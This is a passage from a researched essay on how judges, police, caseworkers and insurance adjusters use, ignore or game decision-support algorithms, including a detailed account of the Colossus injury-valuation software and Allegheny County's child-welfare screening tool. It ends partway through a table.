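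Hierarchy also affects what researchers learn. According to a 2020 review of *Predict and Surveil*, her book about the Los Angeles Police Department, Brayne gained access through a senior officer's approval, and sworn officers were more guarded in formal interviews than civilian analysts. Officers who resist a tool have good reason to hide it from a researcher their superiors let in, so interviews may understate how common resistance is.

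Quiet resistance also leaves the tool in place. For about a decade, the Los Angeles police used PredPol, a program that forecasts where property crimes will occur. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that they dropped it in spring 2020, after years of local resistance and national criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Public opposition probably did more to end its use than anything officers did on patrol.

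### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Courts had been receiving the output of the commission's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument since July 2020. The instrument adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and current offence to estimate a person's risk of being convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Defendants under 21 get five points for age, and those over 49 get none. Totals run from 0 to 18 and are classed as low, typical or high risk.

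Judges did not see the total or the category. A form they receive at sentencing showed "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a pre-sentence investigation report, which might help the judge decide whether the defendant was a candidate for an alternative sentence.

Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the recommendation, and neither could remember it changing a decision about whether to order a report. Judges most often ignored it because they found it unhelpful. They already had settled habits. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports mostly contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant.

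Other judges hardly knew the tool existed. One, who did not believe the county had such a tool, rang a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic disrupted the six months of training that the commission had planned. Judicial training may not have helped much anyway, since one judge had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

The tool was unhelpful partly because its opponents had weakened it. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile. Critics feared that the tool would reproduce racial bias, and an association of chief probation officers called it an unnecessary burden on overwhelmed departments. In response, the commission stopped showing judges the risk scores and changed the prediction target from rearrest to reconviction. After years of negotiation, the recommendation that judges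 received had lost most of its information. A community organiser who had fought the tool described the final version as considerably less damaging.

Judges who understood the recommendation had another reason to reject it. A report could take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant facing a month in jail could spend longer waiting for the report than serving the sentence. One judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Another judge pointed out that people knew the recommendation came from a risk tool and might take a request for more information as a sign of danger, which for a low-risk defendant would be the opposite of what the score meant.

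Pruss argues for abolishing instruments of this kind, has taken part in campaigns against such technology, and hired two consultants from a group that opposed the tool. Only 15 of the 86 judges she approached took part. But the sample is more likely to understate non-use than to exaggerate it, because those who agreed probably knew more about the tool than most, and some who declined said they were too unfamiliar with it. The commission's own analysis also found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. An outside audit before the launch had projected that judges would order reports more consistently across counties, assuming that they all followed the tool.

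The state had still met its legal obligation, though in a way that amounts to token compliance by an institution. A 2010 law required the commission to develop a risk tool for sentencing, and the software now put the tool's recommendation on the form automatically, but most of the judges had never looked for it.

### Citing the score in open court

Judges in pretrial hearings can't overlook a score as easily, because someone reads it out in court. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023, 44 percent of those then assigned to such hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. In a typical five-minute hearing, a pretrial officer presents the score, the lawyers argue, and the judge decides whether to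 detain the defendant or release them, with or without conditions.

Most judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other. One judge, like the screening teams in Douglas County, found scores useful only when they were very high or very low. Another wanted to know what lay behind a high score before accepting it, but relied on the number when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Even a judge who is free to reject a score may therefore defer to it when short of time.

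Judges set scores aside when they thought a score did not match the seriousness of a case. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, because it was due to a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score. The defendant had used a high-capacity magazine, which the tool did not take into account, and Garcia ordered detention.

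Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with a standard statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score did not support their decision, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. This is a spoken form of token compliance, because the judge acknowledges the tool whether or not it influences the decision, just as a caseworker may complete a form after she has already decided. Esthappan suggests that researchers analyse court transcripts to measure the influence of scores, but counting mentions would greatly overstate it. Researchers would need to compare decisions in similar cases with different scores or no score.

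Judges can cite a score to defend a decision as well as to satisfy a requirement. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Judges feared seeing a released defendant in the news after a new crime, and a score gave them a way to defend the release. In one county, they spoke of a "newspaper rule", which meant avoiding decisions that might be in the paper the next day.

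Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimise punitive decisions. This is plausible because judges fear publicity, and nobody holds a judge to account for detaining a person who would have caused no trouble. But in some of the examples the judge was lenient. Hall cited the score to resist a victim's demand for detention, and Garcia rejected a high score to the benefit of a defendant facing a minor drug charge. The interviews are good evidence that judges cite scores selectively, but much weaker evidence that this makes their decisions harsher, because Esthappan did not collect data on outcomes.

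Not every court treats scores this way. In a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. At least 16 percent therefore reported often deciding as the tool recommended without often agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have been deferring to the tool, though a judge can also reach the recommended decision for other reasons.

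### What Danish caseworkers wanted and what they left out

Job centre caseworkers have less standing than judges, but they know things about their clients that nobody else in the system does. Denmark's national labour market agency introduced a tool that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with the Danish Association of Social Workers in autumn 2019, attended by about 35 caseworkers from various public services. They also interviewed five job placement caseworkers, conducted four telephone interviews and carried out nine hours of observation.

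The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people saw much value in it. They were more interested in AI that would strengthen their position with others, for example by supporting a request to management for extra resources for a case, or by helping them justify a job placement programme to the person who had to attend it. This resembles Hall's use of scores in court, because in both situations a prediction backs up a decision that the worker has to defend. However, the workshop is evidence of what caseworkers hoped for, not of how they used a working system. In practice, they might ignore predictions that didn't support their requests.

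Flügge and colleagues also warn against building software around a single caseworker and a single client. Caseworkers prepare for a meeting by combining colleagues' memos with medical reports and papers from unions, and they often have to negotiate what a document means or whether it arrived in time. The record names one person as the decision-maker and leaves out much of this cooperation, so a tool designed from the record would support only part of the work.

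Caseworkers also deliberately left some of their judgments unrecorded. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied how staff at a Danish job centre classified people on welfare benefits. The law provided two categories, 2.2 for people who were ready to work and 2.3 for those who first needed measures to make them employable. Many people fitted neither, because they were too unwell for an ordinary job but could not document a permanent inability to work. Caseworkers informally divided the 2.3s into "light", who might manage a part-time job with support, and "heavy", for whom work seemed unrealistic because of illness, behaviour or other problems.

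The caseworkers could have recorded this distinction but chose not to, for moral reasons. The labels were provisional judgments about a person's character and circumstances, often worked out with others, and writing them down would have made them look like settled facts. Since caseworkers rely on one another's notes, a "heavy" label could also have carried over from one meeting to the next.

The omission can make predictions less accurate. Suppose that 100 people are in category 2.3, and that caseworkers privately consider 40 light and 60 heavy. Within a year, 20 of the light group (50 percent) and 3 of the heavy group (5 percent) find work. A model that has only the official category would give all 100 people a 23 percent chance, which is far too low for the light group and far too high for the heavy group. Medical records or past employment might help the model recover some of the difference,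 but probably not the part that depends on how a caseworker judged someone's behaviour.

Caseworkers in Wisconsin entered scores they knew were inaccurate. The Danish caseworkers entered correct categories but didn't record the distinction they actually used, so an audit would find nothing wrong with their files. Leaving it out protects clients from a lasting label, but a woman whose caseworker has privately given up on her finding work can't dispute a judgment she doesn't know about, even if it affects the help she gets.

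### Standing, publicity and traces

Professional standing explains some of the differences between these workplaces. Court staff could openly ignore a tool, whereas police officers had superiors who wanted them to use theirs. Counsellors in Polish job centres, who seldom changed the profile their software assigned, also had less independence than judges. But professional standing protects people mainly from their managers. Judges in two of Esthappan's four counties faced re-election, and voters and newspapers could punish them for releasing the wrong person.

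How judges treat the score also depends on who else sees it. In Pennsylvania, the recommendation was on a form that judges could leave unread, so most said nothing about it. In the pretrial courts, the prosecutor and the defence both heard the score and could use it in argument, so a judge who wanted to disregard it had to say something. Sharing the score with both sides may therefore turn silent avoidance into token compliance without giving the score more influence on decisions.

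Relationships between staff can also affect how much they trust a tool. In South County, one of Esthappan's sites, judges hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did. Regular contact with the officers might reduce that doubt, which a new model would not necessarily do.

Only some kinds of non-use leave a record. Garrett and Monahan (2020) report in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. The court could count these departures because the recommendations and the decisions were both on file. It held that the county's bail system violated the constitutional right to due process. In Pennsylvania, a single decision not to order a report revealed little, because many judges rarely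 ordered one anyway, so the commission could detect non-use only by comparing rates before and after the launch. Non-use of the Danish labels left no record that could be counted.

### Protecting clients or protecting turf

A worker who avoids a tool may be protecting clients from bad advice or protecting her own authority, and the Pennsylvania interviews contain evidence of both motives. Roughly half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or longer detention. But one judge said seconds into the interview that the voters had "elected" a judge, "not a robot". Seven judges described their own sentencing as better than their colleagues', and several resented any limit on their discretion.

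Pruss considers fear for professional authority an incomplete explanation for why judges ignored the tool, because most of the judges wanted more data and said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines. Wanting more data is weak evidence, since a judge can welcome information because it leaves the decision to her and still resent a recommendation. Following the guidelines is stronger evidence, since guidelines on the length of a sentence restrict a judge far more than a suggestion to order a report. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment also preferred a more detailed tool that the county's probation department already used, which suggests that quality mattered to at least some judges. A judge who has never heard of a tool is not ignoring it to protect defendants or her own authority.

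Rules can also limit what a judge does with a score, whatever the judge thinks of it. Robson's (2024) dissertation, *Risk Roulette*, based on observations of pretrial hearings and interviews with lawyers, criticises earlier research for concentrating on judges' attitudes and neglecting laws and procedures. A 2025 national study, *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, examines such conditions, including whether a defence lawyer is present at the first hearing and whether the court has structured guidelines. If judges with similar opinions use the same tool differently under different procedures, neither account of their motives fully explains their behaviour.

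Interviews alone are unlikely to show whether workers avoid a tool to protect their clients or their own authority, because protecting clients is the more respectable reason to give. A trial could vary the quality of the tool and the monitoring separately. Some judges would receive the existing score and others a demonstrably more accurate one, and managers would track use of the score for half of each group. Researchers would measure the score's influence by comparing decisions in similar cases with and without it. If judges mainly want to protect defendants from bad advice, the better score should have more influence even when managers are tracking its use. If they mainly resent supervision, both scores should have more influence when nobody is tracking their use.

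If workers ignore a tool to protect the people it assesses, they should do so most often where it has a known weakness, such as an outdated criminal record, and should reject unduly harsh advice at least as readily as lenient advice. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. That is hard to explain as protection of defendants, though it does not show that the judges were protecting their own authority either. A judge's motive also doesn't determine the result, because rejecting a score out of pride may spare a defendant from a serious error, and a compassionate judge may be wrong about the risk.

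## Claims adjusters and the Colossus valuation software

Claims adjusters have much less freedom to ignore Colossus than the Pennsylvania judges who ignored a sentencing tool and didn't have to justify it to anyone. Insurers set the monetary values in the software, compare adjusters' settlements with its recommendations and sometimes tie adjusters' pay to the comparison. They also keep whatever they don't pay claimants, so they have a direct interest in how adjusters use the tool.

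The fullest account of Colossus is *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America. The federation's press release, *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012), says its main author, Mark Romano, had been the top Colossus expert at the head office of Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, for almost ten years. Romano knew the software well from tuning it and training staff to use it, but he was writing to persuade regulators to act against insurers. His description of how Colossus works agrees closely with the one in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which contains an agreement between Allstate and state regulators. His claims about what insurers intended, and how widely they underpaid, need more caution.

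### How Colossus values an injury

Colossus began in Australia in 1988, when the Government Insurance Office was losing money and asked a software company to help it reduce claims payments. The company, later called Continuum, licensed the program to American insurers and merged with Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) in 1996. Colossus applied about 10,000 fixed rules. Harleston (1999), in *"Colossus" Personal Injury Software*, a note for the Connecticut legislature, calls it artificial intelligence, though it did not learn from records as the child welfare models do. Representatives of CSC and the insurers met every year to agree on changes to the program's injury codes and severity values.

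An insurer that buys a Colossus licence starts with a benchmark session. CSC presents invented claims to experienced adjusters who know a particular region, and they agree on what each claim is worth. Their answers set the program's initial values. The insurer then enters a sample of claims it has already settled and compares the program's recommendations with what it paid. The insurer can change the values if the recommendations would not save as much as it wants.

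The program has about 600 injury codes, such as 7A01 for whiplash, each with a severity value in points. A claim's total can range from zero to hundreds of thousands of points for the most serious injuries. A curve converts points into dollars, and the insurer can set a different curve for each region. Whiplash claims with the same point total can therefore have different dollar values in two cities. In 2010 Allstate had 119 regions, with at least one in every state. It generally divided a state when settlements for similar claims differed by more than 10 percent.

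The adjuster starts with the claimant's medical records, sorts the information onto a "dissection sheet" and then works through a series of screens. For common injuries such as whiplash she can use a short form, while complicated injuries require a longer "directed interview". She enters the injury codes, the number of visits to each kind of medical specialist, and details such as medication, scans, hospital stays and gaps in treatment. She also chooses a prognosis code for each specialty. Code B means that the patient no longer has complaints, while code D, which leads to a higher value, means that complaints continue and the patient will need future treatment.

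Colossus uses these entries to calculate general damages, the compensation for pain and suffering and similar losses. The adjuster types in the medical bills and lost wages, and the program adds them without assessing them. The adjuster also decides who caused the accident. If she decides that the claimant was partly at fault, she enters a percentage and the program reduces its figure accordingly. The program then produces a report called a consultation, with a recommended range whose low end is usually 20 percent below the top.

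### Tuning and the price of one claim

Insurers check the tuning with the payment rate, which is the actual settlement divided by the top of the Colossus range. The usual target is 1.00, which would mean adjusters settle for $10,000 when the top of the range is $10,000. A higher rate means adjusters are paying more than the program recommends, and an insurer that wanted the software to follow the market would raise the software's values.

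An insurer that wants to pay less can do the opposite and tune the program as though a rate of 1.25 were correct. If benchmark adjusters valued an injury at up to $10,000, the new maximum would be $10,000 divided by 1.25, or $8,000. An adjuster who then decides that the claimant was 10 percent at fault lowers it again.

| Stage | Top of range | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the benchmark session | $10,000 | $8,000 |
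| After tuning to a payment rate of 1.25 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| After a 10 percent deduction for fault | $7,200 | $5,760 |

The highest offer in the claimant's range is now lower than the lowest offer would have been at the start. The adjuster may have entered every detail of the injury correctly and may not know that anyone changed the values. For simplicity, the table leaves out medical bills and lost wages, which tuning doesn't affect. If this claimant also had $3,000 in bills, the top of the range before the deduction for fault would fall from $13,000 to $11,000, about 15 percent.

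Later rounds of tuning use recent settlements, which the insurer "scrubs" by removing claims that could distort the result, such as those where a scar accounts for much of the payment. Some insurers also remove jury verdicts. One reason to do this is that a verdict may reflect a witness's performance in court as much as the injury. But Romano and Hunter argue that a jury's award is the best evidence of what a claim is worth, and an insurer that removes high awards and settlements will find less reason to raise its values.

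Even honest retuning can preserve an earlier cut. Suppose adjusters used to settle a group of similar claims for $10,000 each, and the insurer lowers the top of the software's range to $8,000. If adjusters now settle for $7,600 on average, the payment rate is 0.95. An analyst aiming for 1.00 would have reason to lower the top further but not to restore it, because the old settlements are no longer in the sample. Claimants who hire lawyers or go to trial may push payments back up, unless the insurer removes those cases from the sample too. A payment rate near 1.00 therefore shows that adjusters and the software agree, without showing that either figure is fair.

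### Choosing the codes

An adjuster's choice of code affects only one claim, whereas tuning affects every claim in a region. In Romano and Hunter's example, a radiologist finds a herniated disc on a scan of a patient's neck, and the treating specialist agrees. The insurer has trained the adjuster to check whether the report also says that the disc is pressing on the spine. If it doesn't, she may enter a soft-tissue injury instead, which substantially lowers the recommended range. She can also enter prognosis code B for a patient whose records suggest that treatment will continue.

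An adjuster can have good reason to depart from a doctor's report, since the doctor rarely saw the accident. Regulators found that Allstate's adjusters also considered whether the accident had caused the injury and whether witnesses were credible. But adjusters usually have no medical training, and a mistaken code can look like a routine entry.

Insurers can also take these choices away from adjusters. According to Romano and Hunter, an insurer can forbid adjusters to enter likely future visits or ratings of permanent impairment. It can require them to run medical bills through another program that reduces the amounts, and to enter the lower figures in Colossus. It can press them to look for shared fault in every accident. The claimant may never learn that the adjuster made a deduction for shared fault, and then can't dispute it.

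Romano and Hunter present these as methods insurers can use but don't count how often anyone used them. Romano's experience makes the methods credible, but he managed the system from head office and did not report on a sample of claims. To find out how often adjusters chose codes that were too low, someone would have to compare their entries with the medical records.

### Staying inside the range

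Once the program has produced a range, the insurer has to decide how much freedom to give the adjuster. The best evidence of insurers' rules on this comes from notes by staff at Westfield Insurance, who asked their counterparts at other companies how they used Colossus. Some notes are from a conference of Colossus users, and others are apparently from telephone calls in August 1999. The notes are second-hand, but the speakers were talking to fellow insurers and had little reason to tailor their answers for the public.

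The strictest policy, the "hammer approach", required adjusters to use Colossus for every claim that qualified and to settle within its range. Ohio Casualty took this approach for claims up to $100,000, except those it settled on the first call. Only a manager could waive the program. Another Ohio Casualty employee said that a Colossus supervisor reviewed claims before negotiation and that the company tied pay to Colossus goals.

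Motorists Mutual let adjusters exceed the top of the software's range with a supervisor's approval, and its representative insisted that forcing the software on adjusters was the wrong way to introduce it. At St. Paul, going outside the range was the "adjuster's call", although the company's reports could show whether an adjuster was complying. Grange also measured compliance, and its staff said the company considered the software ineffective if payments did not fall.

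These policies might differ less in practice than they do on paper. A St. Paul adjuster who knew that a report recorded her compliance could feel much the same pressure as an Allegheny County supervisor whose managers counted overrides.

An undated Allstate memo told claims managers to run reports comparing each adjuster's average settlement with the low and high ends of the Colossus range. Adjusters could pay more than the top of the range if the amount was within their authority, but the memo added that they and the company's senior evaluators "want to stay within the Colossus range or below in most cases".

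According to the same memo, Allstate had tuned Colossus to about 20 percent below what its regional offices had been paying on average. An adjuster who had paid the average and now kept to the top of the range would therefore pay a fifth less without being told to. She would be free to pay more, but she would first have to notice that the range was low, and her higher payments would then stand out in her manager's report.

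The memo is good evidence of what Allstate's managers expected but weak evidence of what adjusters thought, because the word "want" is a manager's. Some adjusters may have agreed with the figures, and newer ones may have had no opinion of their own. Romano and Hunter say that the software let insurers hire less experienced people for this work. An adjuster who has never valued a neck injury without Colossus isn't giving up her own judgment when she accepts its range, so she isn't deferring in the strict sense, though the claimant would receive the same offer.

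### "I know how to outsmart Colossus"

Other adjusters learned which answers made Colossus produce the amount they needed, according to a discussion paper that Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote for potential customers some time after December 2000. ISO sold a rival program called Claims Outcome Advisor. The paper reports that many adjusters told ISO, "I know how to outsmart Colossus." It also says that Colossus saved insurers about 20 percent on average in pilot projects, when adjusters entered data diligently and settled within the range. The savings later shrank to between 1 and 7 percent at most companies, which the paper attributes to the workaround.

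On a claim that an insurer would once have settled for $10,000, this means paying $9,300 to $9,900 instead of $8,000. If ISO was right, adjusters had undone most of the software's effect while appearing to follow it. Their settlements would fall inside the recommended range because they had raised the range, much as child welfare caseworkers raised scores to obtain a particular payment or service.

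Romano and Hunter treat the paper as credible because a competitor had no reason to admit that Colossus saved money. That is a fair argument that the savings existed, but ISO had good reason to say they didn't last, since it was offering a product that it said would save insurers 25 to 50 percent more than any other. The decline could also have had other causes, such as changes in tuning or tougher bargaining by claimants' lawyers, and the paper describes the 20 percent figure as "a mixture of folklore and performance".

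The adjusters' motives are also uncertain. Romano and Hunter presume that adjusters wanted to pay claimants what they deserved, but according to the paper, adjusters wanted an answer that would settle the claim. An adjuster with many open files might raise a figure because the claimant's lawyer won't accept less, whether or not the injury justifies it. Whatever her motive, raising the figure lets her avoid asking a supervisor to approve a payment above the range.

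ISO responded by logging every assessment. If an adjuster ran a claim eight or ten times to get a higher number, Claims Outcome Advisor could alert her supervisor, and the paper suggested that she probably needed more training. The log would make this workaround much riskier, but it would not show whether the last figure was wrong, since an adjuster may also rerun a claim after receiving new medical records or correcting a mistake.

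ISO's paper was concerned with revisions that raised the figure. Romano and Hunter want insurers to keep the same kind of record to expose revisions that lowered it. Colossus can save every revision if the insurer chooses that setting, and regulators could then see whether a supervisor had told an adjuster to change her entries to reduce the offer. A complete log would show both kinds of revision, but if an insurer looks only for increases, its adjusters will learn that they can lower the figure without being questioned.

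### The Hensley documents

Most of these internal papers became public through *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action in Arkansas. Georgia Hensley was a customer of Encompass, an Allstate-owned insurer that had used Colossus to assess her injury. The case grew to include many insurers and the makers of the rival programs, and the parties settled it in 2009. Romano and Hunter state, without citing a source, that class members received more than $400 million. The settlement doesn't establish that the defendants underpaid anyone.

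The documents' strongest evidence concerns how CSC sold the program. In one presentation, a slide on what Colossus does listed points such as removing subjectivity. The next slide, on what it "Really" does, listed lower payouts first. A later slide gave average savings of 19.8 percent. When a lawyer asked CSC's director of Colossus services how an insurer could save 15 percent, he replied that the insurer could set the tuning "to potentially achieve" that. A CSC vice president agreed that insurers could turn the tuning up and down like a water spigot.

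CSC also changed its vocabulary. A guide for its consultants warned that senior managers at insurance companies disliked the word "savings" and suggested "consistency" or "benefit" instead. In a 2005 email, a CSC employee doubted that clients had spent millions of dollars "just to get consistent". Romano and Hunter conclude that CSC misled regulators by speaking to them of consistency rather than savings. The guide supports this conclusion, but a company can also avoid a word because it sounds bad in court. Romano and Hunter acknowledge that fear of litigation was the reason for avoiding "savings".

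The published excerpts include policies, sales material and managers' comments, but not the reasoning behind individual settlements. Millions of other pages were still confidential when Romano and Hunter wrote.

### What state regulators found at Allstate

In March 2009, Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining how Allstate had handled injury claims since the mid-1990s. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours reviewing over a million pages, including documents from the Hensley case, obtaining data on nearly two million claims, and interviewing more than 40 current and former claims employees in four states.

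They had planned to finish by reviewing individual claim files, but the four lead states decided this was unnecessary. The agreement therefore contains no finding about the payment of any particular claim. Without that review, nobody checked whether adjusters had chosen the right injury and prognosis codes, the step where Romano and Hunter think underpayment is hardest to detect.

The regulators reported that they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They found no evidence of impropriety in the tuning or in the selection of claims for it, but wanted managers to supervise both more closely. A New York official was more critical in an article from the claims-industry organisation CLM, saying that regional managers had had too much discretion over tuning and that some had included unnecessary data while leaving out important data such as jury verdicts. Those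 omissions could have lowered the values even if nobody intended it.

Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims, and it settled more than 90 percent of these within an "Evaluation Range". After the adjuster had investigated a claim, an experienced colleague called an Evaluation Consultant discussed it with her and set this range, taking the Colossus range into account. How far the 90 percent reflects the software's influence therefore depends on how often consultants copied the Colossus range. If they often departed from it, the figure mainly shows that adjusters followed their senior colleagues. The agreement does not give the share of claims that settled within the Colossus range.

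The regulators also found no evidence of a rule requiring staff to settle within a range of the Colossus value, and the Allstate memo didn't contain one either. Managers may not need such a rule if they compare each adjuster's average with the software's range.

Under the agreement, Allstate promised to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and to keep its claims procedures in a single manual. It could not require adjusters or Evaluation Consultants to base settlements solely on the Colossus value, or reward them for settling above or below it. Allstate also had to review the tuning every 12 to 18 months, aiming for a payment rate close to 1.00 with no more than half of settlements above the recommendation. Staff could remove an unusual claim from the sample only if a factor Colossus did not consider had significantly influenced the payment. Regulators would check compliance every year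 until the end of 2015.

Allstate also paid $10 million to the states rather than to claimants, mainly to train examiners in how insurers use such software. Claims Journal (2010) reported that 45 states would share the money, while Romano and Hunter count 47 in the agreement. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing.

Romano and Hunter consider the agreement weak. They object that the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. Romano says his own pay at Allstate had depended partly on the size of claims payments. The examiners also never interviewed him, which is surprising given his job.

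Under the agreement, adjusters were to use the Evaluation Consultant's range. The Consumer Federation of America therefore goes too far when it states, in an undated alert to consumers, *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims*, that adjusters still had to negotiate from the range that Colossus generated. The agreement also required Allstate's internal auditors to check whether staff had entered data accurately, though an insurer's audit of its own staff is a modest safeguard against entries that favour the insurer.

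### Consistency and lower payments

Insurers have a reasonable case for using such software. Two adjusters may value the same whiplash injury very differently, and a claimant shouldn't receive less because of who handles her file. When Pekin Insurance and another company bought licences, Claims Journal (2005) reported CSC's argument that Colossus reduces subjectivity and so makes payments for similar injuries more consistent. The prompts may also lead an inexperienced adjuster to ask about symptoms she would have missed. Even the regulators who examined Allstate concluded that claims software could benefit the public by making decisions more objective and efficient.

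Consistency alone would not reduce the average payment. An insurer that used to settle two similar claims for $6,000 and $14,000 could pay $10,000 for each without changing the total. Paying $8,000 for each would be just as consistent but would save 20 percent. An insurer that reports large savings therefore has to explain why its earlier payments were too high, not only why they varied.

Before Allstate redesigned its claims process in the 1990s, its data showed that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and payments across the industry, so it may have been paying too much. But overpayment would justify lower payments only for the claims Allstate had overvalued. A 20 percent cut across the board also reduces offers to people whose earlier settlements would have been fair or too low.

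The critics point to advice that the consulting firm McKinsey gave Allstate during the redesign. One slide included the words "Allstate gains, others must lose" and listed claimants among the likely losers. Romano and Hunter say that McKinsey was central to persuading Allstate to adopt Colossus, but according to the regulators, Allstate began to evaluate the software separately. Even if the slide wasn't about Colossus, it is evidence of what Allstate's advisers wanted from the claims department while adjusters were learning to use the program.

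Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, told CLM that the examination had found no convincing evidence that Allstate used Colossus to make systematically low offers. That accurately summarizes the regulators' conclusion, but they reached it without opening the claim files. Rising payments would not rule out low offers either. If the pain and suffering part of a claim falls from $10,000 to $8,000 while medical bills rise from $3,000 to $6,000, the total still rises from $13,000 to $14,000. Romano and Hunter therefore advise regulators to examine the two parts separately.

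Allstate's notice to claimants describes good-faith handling, with the Colossus figure as one factor among many and a promise of a prompt, fair decision based on an appropriate investigation. Whether adjusters can keep that promise depends on how free they are to act on the other factors. The consumer group's alert explains that an insurer owes a duty of good faith to its own policyholder, but not to a stranger whom that policyholder has injured. The Hensley case concerned policyholders' claims against their own insurer, under coverage for accidents with uninsured or underinsured drivers. Because these policyholders had paid for protection, a range set low in advance is harder to defend than a hard bargain with a stranger.

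### Who owns and uses Colossus in 2026

CSC became part of DXC Technology in 2017, so DXC probably owns Colossus now. DXC advertises a claims product, Assure Claims, that includes bodily injury evaluation. The owner may soon change. *DXC in Advanced Talks to Sell Insurance Software Unit for $2.4 Billion* (Vinn, 2026) reported in October that the buyer would be Eldridge Industries, a private investment firm. Later that month, DXC's chief executive confirmed that talks were continuing, according to *DXC CEO Fernandez* (Kovar, 2026). No sale appears to have closed by early December.

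It is harder to establish which insurers still use the program. CLM put the share at nearly a quarter of the 100 largest US insurers around the time of the Allstate agreement. The consumer group's alert, from about the same period, named 24 users, including Allstate, Nationwide and USAA, and listed Progressive and Liberty Mutual as users of Claims Outcome Advisor. Both sources are some 15 years old, and insurers may have changed products since. The agreement that obliged Allstate to tell claimants about Colossus expired at the end of 2015.

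It is also unclear whether any independent researcher has published a field study of adjusters using Colossus. The accounts above come from a former Allstate manager, rival vendors, insurers' notes and regulators, and none is based on following adjusters through a claim from the medical records to the settlement. The regulators came closest when they interviewed Allstate's staff, but the agreement made their working papers confidential.

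## What happens to cases when workers depart from the tool

Hospital and foster care records may show what happened to a child whose report a team closed despite a high score, whereas a Colossus valuation can't be checked against a later event. Researchers have used such records to find out whether children and families fare better or worse when staff follow a score in some cases and not others.

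### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, a software fault showed screeners wrong scores, which no researcher could justify doing deliberately with real children. After the AFST's launch in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores staff saw, the correct scores as the researchers later calculated them, and what staff decided. The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the launch.

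Staff investigated 66 percent of all the reports that the tool flagged for automatic screen-in, and 57 percent of those it flagged only because of the fault. The 66 percent includes the wrongly flagged reports, so the rate for correctly flagged reports must have been more than nine percentage points higher than the rate for wrongly flagged ones.

Scores that were too low misled staff even less. Among reports that showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated reports that should have carried the flag about as often whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

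The study is good evidence that screeners used information other than the score, but weak evidence that they can tell when a score is wrong. They could depart from a wrong score without spotting the error, because they had heard the caller and the family's records were still correct in the county's data system. A screener who read there that the family had been investigated several times would take the report seriously without realising that a score of 12 was wrong. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not notice it.

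The 57 percent is harder to interpret. It is well above the 45 percent of all reports that staff investigated, which could mean that staff investigated some families only because of a false flag. But most of the errors were small, so many of the wrongly flagged families would have scored just below the threshold without them. The data can't show how many of these families would have been investigated without the flag.

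Investigators' later decisions give some idea of whether staff were right to depart from the low scores. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of those that should have scored higher for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Investigators don't see the score, but they could read the same family history as the screeners, so their decisions are only partly independent of the screeners' decisions. The comparison also leaves out every report that staff closed without an investigation.

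These screeners had learned the job before the tool was introduced and were used to reading the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. This question matters more each year because fewer of the staff have worked without a score.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Staff who can overrule a tool may correct its biases or add their own. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the county's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The comparison leaves out reports that staff had no power to decide. The table shows the percentage of children whose reports the county investigated, or would have investigated under the policy.

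| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 |
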